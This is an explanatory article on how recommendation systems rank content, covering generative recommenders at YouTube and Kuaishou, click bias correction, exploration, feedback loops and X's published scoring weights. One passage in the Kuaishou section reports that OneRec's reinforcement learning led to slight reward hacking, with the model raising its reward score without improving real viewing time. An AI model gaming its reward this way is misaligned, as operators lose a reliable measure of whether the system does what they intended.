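Limiting recommendations to recent videos is harder with a generative model than with a search index. A platform can remove old videos from an index, but a generative model may produce only the IDs of videos that the platform then has to discard. Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, solved this for YouTube by arranging the IDs of all permitted videos in a tree. At each step, the program sets a token's probability to zero if no permitted ID continues with that token.

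The model in their test resembles PLUM, has 3 billion parameters and uses IDs of eight tokens with 2,048 possible values each. That allows about 3 × 10²⁶ IDs, far more than the 100 million to a billion videos in the catalogue. The team restricted the model to 20 million videos from the previous seven days and used it as an extra source of candidates for a short-video home feed. Views of videos less than a week old, which YouTube had chosen to promote, rose by 5.1%, while click-through rose by only 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.29%). The model did not learn to prefer fresh videos from viewers' clicks, since the restriction applies only when the model generates suggestions.

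Su and colleagues also found that Semantic IDs alone do not solve the problem of new items. They trained a model on Amazon reviews without the newest 2% of beauty products, then tested it on shoppers whose next product was one of these. Its first suggestion was never correct. When they restricted it to new products, it was right 4.29% of the time, compared with 0.42% for random guessing. The model had learned something useful about the new products but always ranked familiar ones higher.

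### Kuaishou's single model

PLUM replaces only the first stage of YouTube's recommender, while Kuaishou tried to replace every stage of its own. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a single model that generates recommendations directly, and reported a 1.6% increase in watch time. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that represents each video as three tokens and learns first from the videos Kuaishou had already shown people. Training on those videos alone would mostly teach it to imitate the old recommender, so the company added *reinforcement learning*, in which a system makes choices and training raises the probability of those that receive a high reward.

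The reward usually comes from a second network, the *reward model*, which predicts a combined score from outcomes such as long views, likes and comments. For a sample of 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos each and the reward model scores them all. The training program then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the others for that user:

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

With rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the advantages are about −1.0, −0.3 and +1.4. Training makes the third video more likely and the other two less likely. Each reward is for a single video, not for the viewer's behaviour over the following weeks.

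PLUM's reward can only favour some past clicks over others, whereas OneRec's reward model can score videos the viewer was never shown. This lets OneRec go beyond the old system's choices, but it also lets training exploit the reward model's mistakes. In one experiment, the reward was the predicted chance that someone would view the video. A change in the training method raised the average reward by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app over the old system rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. Kuaishou attributes this to slight *reward hacking*, meaning that the model learned to score well without improving the outcome the score was meant to represent.

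Reinforcement learning had other side effects. More than half of the IDs that OneRec generated no longer matched any video. Engineers added a separate reward for valid IDs, which raised the valid share to 95%. Without filters, OneRec also showed more viral clips from accounts that repackage other people's videos. When such clips exceeded a chosen share of recommendations, engineers reduced the reward for them, which cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time held steady. Kuaishou's choice of that share is a decision about what the platform should look like.

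The main live test casts some doubt on whether one model replaced the whole system. When OneRec worked alone, time spent in the main app was almost unchanged (+0.01%) and likes fell by 2.00%. When the reward model picked the best of OneRec's suggestions, time spent rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%. Matching a mature system at about a tenth of its running cost is impressive, but OneRec made clear gains only when a second model scored its candidates, much as a ranking model does.

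Other results suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when the model generates only a few videos. With 32 videos per request, it raised the change in time spent from −0.10% to +0.39%. With 512, the change rose only from 1.66% to 1.75%, presumably because the longer list already contained most of the good options. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes generative recommenders better at ranking but worse at finding candidates.

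For its next version, Kuaishou used users' real responses as the reward. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares each viewing time with the same person's viewing times for videos of similar length, much as Zhan and colleagues did across all users. The top quarter of views get a reward of +1, explicit dislikes get −1 and the rest are ignored. Time spent in the main app rose by 0.27% with the reward model and 0.30% with real viewing times, while comments rose by 15.5% and 0.9% respectively. Both groups used the same network design, so the difference came from the reward.

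Generating IDs spread attention to more videos at YouTube, but it does not always do so. When OneRec-V2 handled every request in a separate test group, views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main Kuaishou app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite.

### Deployments in 2026

Generative recommendation has since spread to other services. Kuaishou extended it to online shopping with *OneMall* (2026), and ByteDance applied it to advertisements in *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin*. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) cites reports from Spotify on podcasts, from Snapchat, and from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company.

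Older designs that don't generate anything have also adopted Semantic IDs. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how YouTube replaced the individual video embeddings in its homepage ranking model with embeddings of Semantic ID tokens. Overall results stayed level, while click-through measures for fresh content rose by 0.59% to 1.11%. Ranking models at Kuaishou and Meta also use Semantic IDs, according to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026).

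*Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that the IDs are becoming a bottleneck. Li and colleagues report that YouTube usually keeps a set of codebooks for months or years. A model that retrains daily on new clicks can therefore be using a much older grouping of videos by similarity.

Kuaishou also still uses separate stages. In the third quarter of 2026, it expanded its use of GoalRank, a generative re-ranking model, in short-video recommendation, according to *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a report on the company's results by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The gain Kuaishou highlighted was more time spent watching short videos.

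## How can a system learn from clicks that its own rankings produced?

A click log records responses only to the items that the ranking system showed, in the positions where it showed them. It gives no direct evidence of how people would have responded to other items, or to the same items in other positions. A model trained on the log can therefore learn the effects of the old ranking as if they were users' preferences.

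*Position bias* is the tendency of items shown higher to attract more clicks, regardless of their merit. *Selection bias* arises because the log has no labels for items the system didn't show. (Some engineers use "selection bias" for both.) A *feedback loop* forms when a model trained on the log determines what people see next, and their responses become its training data. A mediocre video that happens to start near the top can collect clicks because of its position, and those clicks help to keep it there.

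Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, found that click rates in YouTube's list of suggestions beside a video fall sharply from the first place to the ninth. Part of the fall reflects good ranking, since the best matches should be at the top, and part is position bias, but click counts alone cannot show how much each contributes.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

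Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple *examination model* of how people use search results:

P(click) = P(user looks at the result) × P(user clicks, having looked)

The first factor depends only on the result's rank, and the second only on how well the result suits the user.

Suppose a search engine shows page A at rank 1 and page B at rank 4 in 1,000 searches. Everyone looks at rank 1, but only a quarter of users look at rank 4. Page A suits 30% of searchers and page B suits 60%. A gets 300 clicks and B gets 150, so the raw counts make A look twice as good. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the chance that the user looked at that rank, which is the click's *propensity*. A click at rank 4 counts as 1/0.25 = 4 clicks, so B's total becomes 600 and A's stays at 300, in proportion to the share of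 searchers each page suits.

The same weights make it possible to judge a new ranking from clicks on an old one. Joachims and colleagues measure how bad a ranking is by adding up the ranks of the relevant results. If the relevant ones are at ranks 2 and 5, the loss is 7, and a better ranking would have a lower total:

true loss = Σ rank(*y*) · *r*(*y*)

Here *r*(*y*) is 1 if result *y* is relevant to this user and 0 if it isn't. The log reveals relevance only through clicks, so the estimate adds up the clicked results alone:

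estimated loss = Σ rank(*y*) / *p*(*y*)

In this formula, rank(*y*) is the result's place in the new ranking, and *p*(*y*) is the chance that the user looked at the place the old ranking gave it. Assume for now that users click on every relevant result they see and on nothing else. A relevant result then contributes rank(*y*)/*p*(*y*) with probability *p*(*y*), and zero otherwise. On average it contributes *p*(*y*) · rank(*y*)/*p*(*y*) = rank(*y*), which is its share of the true loss. The estimate for a single search may be far off, but the average over many searches approaches the true value.

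The method sums only over clicked results, so it doesn't matter whether an unclicked result was irrelevant or unseen. If users sometimes click on irrelevant results, the estimated loss is wrong, but the best ranking still has the lowest estimated loss provided that users are more likely to click on a result they look at if it is relevant.

That guarantee holds only if the error rates are the same at every rank, which may not be true in practice. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) lists *trust bias* and *outlier bias* among the other distortions in click data. Trust bias means that people who have looked at a result are more likely to click on it because the engine ranked it highly. Outlier bias means that an item draws attention because it stands out from its neighbours.

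### The cost in variance

A few clicks at rarely seen ranks can get very large weights, which makes the estimate less reliable. Over 1,000 searches, the estimate of page B's 60% would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points with B at rank 1, and by about 4.5 points at rank 4. At a rank that only 1% of users look at, B would get around six clicks, each counting as 100, and the typical error would be 24 points.

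Engineers can limit this by *clipping*, which sets a minimum value for the propensities. With a minimum of 0.05, no click counts more than 20 times. The estimates become steadier but too low, and the estimate for B at the rarely seen rank would be about 12% instead of 60%.

Joachims and colleagues tested the trade-off by simulating clicks on Yahoo search data that people had rated for relevance. With few clicks, a model that ignored position bias did better than the weighted model, though clipping narrowed the gap. As the number of clicks grew, the uncorrected model hardly improved, because the additional clicks had the same bias. The weighted model approached the quality of a model trained on the human ratings.

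### Finding out how often people look

The weights require an estimate of how often users look at each rank. Joachims and colleagues estimated this with a small experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21 before showing the list. If top results get clicks in 40% of searches when they stay at rank 1 and in 10% when they move to rank 4, users look at rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1. The quality of the results cancels out because both figures concern results that the engine had ranked first. Only the ratios matter, since multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the order of competing rankings unchanged. The lowest estimate was about 0.12 times the rate at rank 1.

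They then trained a ranking model on 21 days of ordinary clicks, about 7,200 in all, and tested it by *interleaving*, in which the engine mixes two rankings into one list and records which ranking's results get more clicks. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, the weighted model won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It also beat a model trained on the same clicks without the weights, by 95 to 60 with 102 ties. The second comparison is more informative because the two models differed only in the weights. Both margins were statistically significant, but the test covered only one small engine with a specialist audience.

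The examination rates don't have to be exact. In the simulations, setting the small rates somewhat too high did little harm, but setting them too low could make the ranking worse by giving a few clicks too much weight. A single set of rates may not fit everyone, though. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that most methods assume an average user, although people browse differently, and propose rates that depend on the user.

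Swapping results also makes the ranking slightly worse during the experiment, so other researchers have looked for alternatives. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, learn the ranking model and the examination rates together from ordinary clicks. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (2025) separates the effect of position from that of merit without explicit examination rates, using variation in the ranking that its first-stage model does not explain.

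### YouTube's position network

Zhao and colleagues also wanted a correction that needed no random experiments, because behaviour on YouTube and the popularity of its videos can change a great deal from one day to the next. They added a small side network, or "shallow tower", to a ranking model that predicts several kinds of response at once. The main network receives the features of the viewer and the video, while the side network receives the position on the screen and the type of device. The model adds their outputs and turns the sum into a probability, as in logistic regression:

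*z* = *f*(viewer, video) + *g*(position, device)

Both networks learn from the same log. When a video at the top gets a click, training can credit part of it to position through *g*, rather than all of it to the viewer's interest through *f*. If *g* is 1.39 lower at rank 4 than at rank 1, the odds of a click there are a quarter as high, because e^(−1.39) = 0.25. This is almost the same as the examination model when clicks are rare, but the two differ when clicks are common. If 80% of viewers would click on a video at the top, the side network's correction predicts 50% at rank 4, while the examination model predicts 20%.

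Candidates have no positions when YouTube ranks them, so the system treats the position as missing. As a result, *g* adds the same amount to every candidate on a given device and cannot affect their order. Training prepares the model for this by hiding the position in 10% of the examples, which also keeps the model from relying too heavily on position.

In a live test, the side network raised YouTube's engagement metric by 0.24%. Feeding the position into the main network as an ordinary feature lowered the metric by 0.07%, perhaps because a large network can mix the effect of position with everything else it has learned. Training the main network to make predictions independent of position raised the metric by only 0.01%. The side network's correction helped the system find videos people would watch, but Zhao and colleagues give no satisfaction result for this test, so we can't tell whether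 people liked those videos more.

The side network can separate interest from position only if similar videos appear in different places. Suppose the old system always put cooking videos first for one group of viewers. Their clicks could equally reflect a love of cooking or a habit of clicking whatever is on top. Random swaps remove this ambiguity, which is their main advantage over methods that learn from ordinary logs.

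### Scanning down the list

The examination model assumes that the chance of looking at a result depends only on its rank. In the *cascade model*, it also depends on the results above. The user starts at the top and considers each result in turn, clicking on it or skipping to the next. In the basic version, a click ends the search, which suits someone who wants a single answer. A common extension adds a chance *q* that the user gives up after a skip. If *c*ⱼ is the chance of a click on result *j* once the user considers it, then

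P(user reaches rank *k*) = (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *q*) × … × (1 − *c*ₖ₋₁)(1 − *q*)

Suppose a user reads down a list of results, stops after a click, and has a probability *q* of 0.1 of leaving after each result they don't click. If the first three results have click chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 when the user reaches them, the user reaches the third 32% of the time. Replacing the top result with a weaker one that has a click chance of 0.1 raises this to 58%. The third result then gets nearly twice as many clicks, although neither it nor its rank has changed.

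In the cascade model, a click also implies that the user preferred the clicked result to those they skipped. Joachims and colleagues note that these comparisons are fairly accurate but can only favour a lower result over a higher one. A ranking model trained on them without safeguards therefore tends to reverse the old ranking. Joachims and colleagues suggest using the cascade model to supply the propensities for weighting instead.

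Short-video feeds need yet another model of position bias. *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds* (2023) observes that people interact with these feeds very differently from web search results. Because videos play automatically, the viewer at least briefly considers every one they reach. Position matters mainly because people close the app before they get to the later videos.

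### Showing items in order to learn about them

Weighting clicks can't correct the model's estimate for an item that users had no chance of seeing, because there are no clicks to weight. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates. If a model overrates a video, the system shows it, viewers ignore it, and training on that result lowers the prediction. But if the model predicts a click rate of 3% for a video whose true rate is 8%, the system may never show it, and the error can last indefinitely.

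*Exploration* means showing items partly to learn how people respond to them. The simplest method fills a small share of places with random items, but most of those will suit the viewer badly. A more efficient method favours items for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method on a short-video platform with billions of users. The system ranks each video by a random score drawn from a bell curve around its predicted score. Suppose an established video has a prediction of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new one has a prediction of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The new video ranks higher in about 31% of draws. If further showings confirm the 0.45 and reduce its standard deviation to 0.02, that share falls to about 1%.

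The width of the curve comes from the last layer of the neural network, which describes each pairing of viewer and video by a list of numbers φ:

variance = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

The matrix Σ sums the products of these numbers over all training examples, and σ² is a constant for noise. If φ were a single number equal to 1 in every example, Σ would be roughly the number of examples *n*, and the variance would be σ²/*n*. With many numbers, the variance is small for pairings that resemble much of the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. In a six-week test, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were. The number of topics a user responded to positively rose by 1.25%.

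Ordinary A/B tests tend to underestimate the value of exploration. Users in the test group see more videos that turn out badly, but when their responses show that a video is good, the system can recommend it to everyone, including the control group. Su, Wang and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might explore only 5% of the videos, while a control group of the same size gets a separate 5% without exploration.

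The exploring system in this test reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for those places and had to compete normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached 10,000 positive responses than in the control group. The increase was similar at one million and ten million responses, so exploration also found videos that later became very popular. The gap grew over time, partly because creators in the exploring group produced more successful videos.

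To connect this with users' experience, the team hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. They used a model of survey answers to predict how many people had satisfying visits each day. That number fell, and it fell further when more videos were hidden. The team infers that a larger supply of discoverable videos would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but the experiment removed videos rather than adding them, and the team acknowledges that the benefit of adding more may level off.

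Exploration can also happen by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an experiment in which a Chinese short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed. For a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to sleep, for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks afterwards. According to the paper, the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. Their responses to the clips provided that information, and the feed then showed them more celebrity content.

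The size of the effect calls for some caution. The boost stopped for each user after one clip, and 18.5% of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If that difference explains the whole effect, one clip of under 30 seconds led each additional recipient to spend roughly 15 minutes more in the app every day. A lasting change in the feed could in principle produce that increase, but it is large for so little new data.

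### When do feedback loops narrow what people see?

Most of the evidence on long-running loops comes from simulations, because companies rarely share the necessary data. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users who each chose one item at every step. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Retraining made users' choices more alike even though their preferences were fixed, without a matching gain in the value they got from those choices. The users who benefited least had become the most alike in their choices.

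The simulation's design leaves recommenders little opportunity to be useful, because users know on average 98% of an item's value before they choose. Rank still affects their choices, and an item in fourth place gets a third of the weight of one in first. Under these assumptions, an imperfect ranking mostly pulls people away from good choices they could have made by themselves.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used records of real purchases on Amazon and real listening on the music service Last.fm to start their simulations. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied how often users followed the recommendations. The results depended heavily on both the algorithm and the catalogue:

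| Change from never to always following recommendations | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of demand on popular items | Generally rises, for one algorithm from 0.71 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Changes little |
| Overlap between users' choices | More than doubles for three algorithms | Rises by at most about 15%, and falls slightly for one algorithm |

The Amazon data contained 1,448 items for about 1,000 users, so purchases overlapped a lot from the start. On Last.fm, 366 listeners had 9,254 artists to choose from, and their histories overlapped much less. In both datasets, an algorithm that recommends items similar to a user's past choices spread some demand to obscure items, while other algorithms concentrated demand on already popular items.

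Whether recommendations make each person's consumption more varied depends on the comparison. At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied histories, especially on Last.fm. The same group's earlier *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) also concluded that the feedback loop increases individual variety. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed the same users over time, variety fell steadily, which they attribute to the loop. Their own results give reason to doubt this explanation, because variety also fell among simulated users who never followed a recommendation. Those users drew 40% of their options from their previous choices, so repetition would build up without any recommender.

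Field experiments conflict as well. The review by Barlacchi and colleagues cites research in which recommendations led individuals to explore more but concentrated total demand on fewer products. It also cites studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of people's listening. Field experiments also tend to be short, whereas a loop may need many rounds of retraining to show its effect. The test by Su, Wang and colleagues was unusual because it ran for three months and kept the two groups' videos apart. It provides good evidence that a system without deliberate exploration leaves many potentially popular videos undiscovered, but it did not measure whether users' choices became more alike.

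## How do many predictions become one ranking?

Correcting for position gives a fairer estimate of how likely a viewer is to click, but a click is still weak evidence that the viewer valued the video. A rating is better evidence, but viewers can rate only videos they have opened. Zhao and colleagues' ranking model for YouTube therefore predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Training uses cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error for quantities.

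### Sharing one network between predictions

Ranking systems usually predict every kind of response with a *shared bottom*, a design in which all the predictions use the same lower layers and each response has a small network of its own on top. This takes less computation than running a separate network for each response, which matters because the system has to score hundreds of candidates while the viewer waits. Sharing also helps with rare responses such as likes, which offer few examples to learn from. Much of what a network learns from clicks, including which viewers follow which topics, is also useful for predicting likes.

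Sharing parameters can do harm when the responses being predicted are only weakly related. For example, if sensational titles raise clicks but lower ratings, click examples push the shared parameters one way and rating examples push them another, and both predictions may get worse.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the shared layers with a *multi-gate mixture of experts*. The "experts" are several smaller networks that all read the same input. Each prediction *k* has its own "gate", which decides how much to draw on each expert:

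input to prediction *k* = *g*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*f*₂(*x*) + …

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and the gate's weights *g* are positive and add up to 1. The gate computes these weights from the features with a softmax, so the mixture can vary between viewers and videos.

Suppose three experts output 2, 0 and −1 for a video (in practice each outputs a list of numbers). If the click gate's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the click prediction starts from 1.3. If the rating gate's weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the rating prediction starts from −0.4. During training, the correction to each expert's output is proportional to its gate weight, so an error in the click prediction corrects the first expert's output seven times as strongly as the third's. Experts can therefore specialise where responses conflict and remain shared where they agree, without an engineer specifying where to do each.

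*How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) reports that this design raised both watch time and satisfaction, as measured by surveys, in live tests on YouTube. A team can usually raise one at the other's expense by changing how much each counts in the ranking score, so a gain in both suggests that the predictions got better.

### Multiplying or adding

YouTube's system combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. A standard way to do this is to raise each prediction to a power and multiply the results:

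score = P(click)^*w*₁ × P(like)^*w*₂ × …

Other platforms add the predictions instead, which can change the order. Suppose one video has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a like, and another has 10% and 4%. If a like counts twice as much as a click, adding gives 0.22 and 0.18, so the first video ranks higher. Multiplying with equal powers gives 0.002 and 0.004, so the second ranks higher. Multiplying favours videos that do reasonably well on every prediction, while adding lets one strong prediction make up for a weak one.

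The two methods also treat rare actions differently. If likes became ten times rarer for every video, all the products would shrink by the same factor and the order would stay the same. In a sum, likes would count for about a tenth as much unless engineers raised their weight. Interpreting the one set of weights that a large platform has published therefore requires considering how rare each action is.

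### Twitter's formula

X is a text feed, but it is the rare platform that has made its formula public. In March 2023 the company, then still called Twitter, released much of its recommendation code. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities:

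score = *w*₁P(like) + *w*₂P(reply) + *w*₃P(repost) + …

The table compares the 2023 weights with those X released in August 2026. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists the 2023 weights, and *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), reproduces the later ones. A dash means the list has no separate weight for that action.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
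|---|---|---|
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Opening the author's profile, then liking or replying to a post | 12 | – |
| Opening the conversation, then liking or replying | 11 | – |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | – |
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Quoting the post, or sending it by direct message | – | 5 each |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
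| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watching half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like from this viewer and a 1% chance of a reply. Under the 2023 weights it scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. Post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.415 and ranks higher. If B also has a 0.1% chance of a report, its score drops by 0.369 to 0.046, and A ranks higher. The two posts tie when B's chance of a report is about one in 1,600.

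The score is an expected number of points. If Twitter showed post A to 1,000 viewers like this one, the post would get about 100 likes, worth 50 points, and 10 replies, worth 135. The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, because doubling every estimated chance of a reply would have the same effect on the ranking as doubling the reply weight.

Narayanan approved of two features of the formula. Negative feedback had a large weight, so people could improve their feeds by rejecting posts. The formula also appeared to leave out *dwell*, the time someone pauses on a post while scrolling. Narayanan argued that ranking by dwell amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never share.

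The release also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. How far a higher score moves a post up each feed depends on the other posts competing there, so subscribers' posts didn't necessarily get two to four times as many views.

### The Grok-based code of 2026

X replaced this system with one built around a Transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and published the new code on 20 January 2026. The older system relied on hundreds of hand-made features, according to Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. X (2026) wrote in the project's description that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The new model uses the viewer's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions.

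For each post the model predicts 15 actions:

- **Positive:** liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, viewing a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling, and following the author.
- **Negative:** tapping "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author, and reporting the post.

Dwell, which Narayanan had been glad not to find in 2023, is now among them.

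The model scores each post independently of the other candidates. A post's score is therefore the same whatever else is in the batch, so X can store and reuse it.

X's January code contained the formula, but X withheld the weights, the training data and the trained model, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) noted. The scoring code reproduced in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* names each weight without giving its value. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun called the code a "redacted" version of the algorithm and objected that it gave a pretence of transparency.

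A second release, on 15 May, added a small trained model of about three gigabytes, so that outsiders could run the whole process from finding posts to ranking them. The model has only two layers and is meant for demonstration. X also published code for placing advertisements and classifying content, but according to Hello AI, it still withheld the module containing the weights.

X finally published the weights on 13 August, together with the code it uses to train and run the full-size model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger. An anonymous guide, *What's missing* (2026), lists what X still withheld, including the live model's trained parameters, the prompts for its content classifiers, the advertising auction and several safety thresholds.

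### Why a report weighs 468 times as much as a like

The weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like (234 against 0.5), and within a day of the August release people were claiming that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this, as Antipov (2026) describes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Reports are on average more than 1,000 times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to influence the score.

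If the average chance of a like is 5%, the average chance of a report is below 0.005%. The predicted like then adds 0.025 to a typical post's score and the predicted report subtracts at most 0.012, so the report counts for less on most posts. It becomes decisive only when the model predicts an unusually high chance of a report, as with post B.

A weight therefore reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. The same caution applies to copying a link, which has 40 times the weight of a like. The order depends on how much each term varies between candidates. If the chance of a like ranges from 2% to 12% across the posts in a feed, likes can change a post's score by 0.05. If the chance of a copied link ranges from 0.01% to 0.11%, copied links can change it by only 0.02.

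Small weights can mislead too. Dwell time has a weight of 0.004, but it multiplies a length of time rather than a probability. If the model predicts dwell time in seconds, a predicted ten-second pause adds 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

### Adjustments after the sum

The weighted sum isn't the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, traces several further steps. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author. If *k* of the author's posts already rank higher, the multipliers reported there fit the formula

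multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*

which gives 1 for the first post, 0.625 for the next and 0.4375 for the one after that.

Under the August weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B, with no risk of a report, scores 0.16. If B comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.12, which is still above A's. If it is also that stranger's second post in the ranking, its score falls to 0.075, below A's. With a 0.1% chance of a report, B's total would be −0.074 before either reduction. X compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so posts with negative totals rank below all the others but keep their order among themselves.

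X also occasionally lifts a post by a little-known author to around 15th or 16th place, as a form of exploration. Another step spreads out posts that are too similar. X then rearranges posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. A company can keep many hand-made rules like these even after it removes hand-made features from its model.

### Who sets the weights?

Engineers choose values for the weights, run an A/B test and keep the change if the launch metric improves. Ordinary training can't find the weights because the log has a label for each prediction, such as whether the viewer replied, but none for the correct score. Twitter stored the weights apart from the rest of its code because it adjusted them often. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter's older code treats the weights as settings, with zeros as placeholders, that engineers can change without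 releasing new software.

Outsiders can see some of these changes. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics repeated an early interpretation of the 2023 formula in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. Twitter soon replaced those numbers, and in the revised list a reply is worth 13.5 reposts.

The X user Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, has tracked the penalty for "not interested" since August. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives values of −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10% and the last is 5%, which suggests that engineers are adjusting the weight in small steps and checking the results. Relative to likes, the penalty has shrunk, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over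 the same months. One "not interested" was worth 86 likes in August and is worth 79 now. Mick concludes that "not interested" now counts for more, but only the ratios between weights affect the order.

Companies usually keep their reasons for a change private, but X explained one change. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led to more of the posts that provoked them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes the post. X responded by giving predicted replies more weight when they are to a friend. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The boost applies only to original posts whose author and viewer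 follow each other. Bier said the change had greatly reduced ragebait, but the Engadget reporter saw no improvement in their feed.

The episode shows that a weight can produce a bad ranking even when the predictions are accurate. A reply weight rewards furious and friendly replies equally, because the label records only that someone replied. Facebook's 2018 reweighting of its feed had the same problem. X chose to guess the tone of a conversation from the relationship between the two people.

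Testing by hand becomes impractical as the number of weights grows. Twenty weights with three possible values each have about 3.5 billion combinations. An automated search gives different settings to small groups of users, estimates how the launch metric depends on the weights, and uses that estimate to choose which settings to try next. *Combining Models for Better User Satisfaction in Video Recommendation* (Florian, Drdák and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar automatic method for balancing models of clicks and watch time, which beat a strong baseline on live traffic. YouTube has gone further and replaced part of its fixed formula with a learned one.

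When a program sets the weights automatically, they depend on the launch metric rather than on an engineer's judgement of what is valuable. An engineer might double the weight on replies because they believe conversation is valuable, but a search program will double it whenever that raises the metric. If the metric is time spent in the app and arguments keep people there, the program can favour arguments without anyone deciding that it should.

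### What can published code show about an objective?

The August release lets anyone check some details of how X scores posts. A higher predicted chance that the user will report a post lowers its score, opening the author's profile has a weight of zero, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Before 2023, outsiders could only guess at these details.

They still can't calculate the score of a real post for a real person, because the score depends on probabilities that come from parameters X has not released. Publishing those parameters could expose users' private behaviour, as Narayanan pointed out about the 2023 release. He also argues that data matters much more than code, since two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

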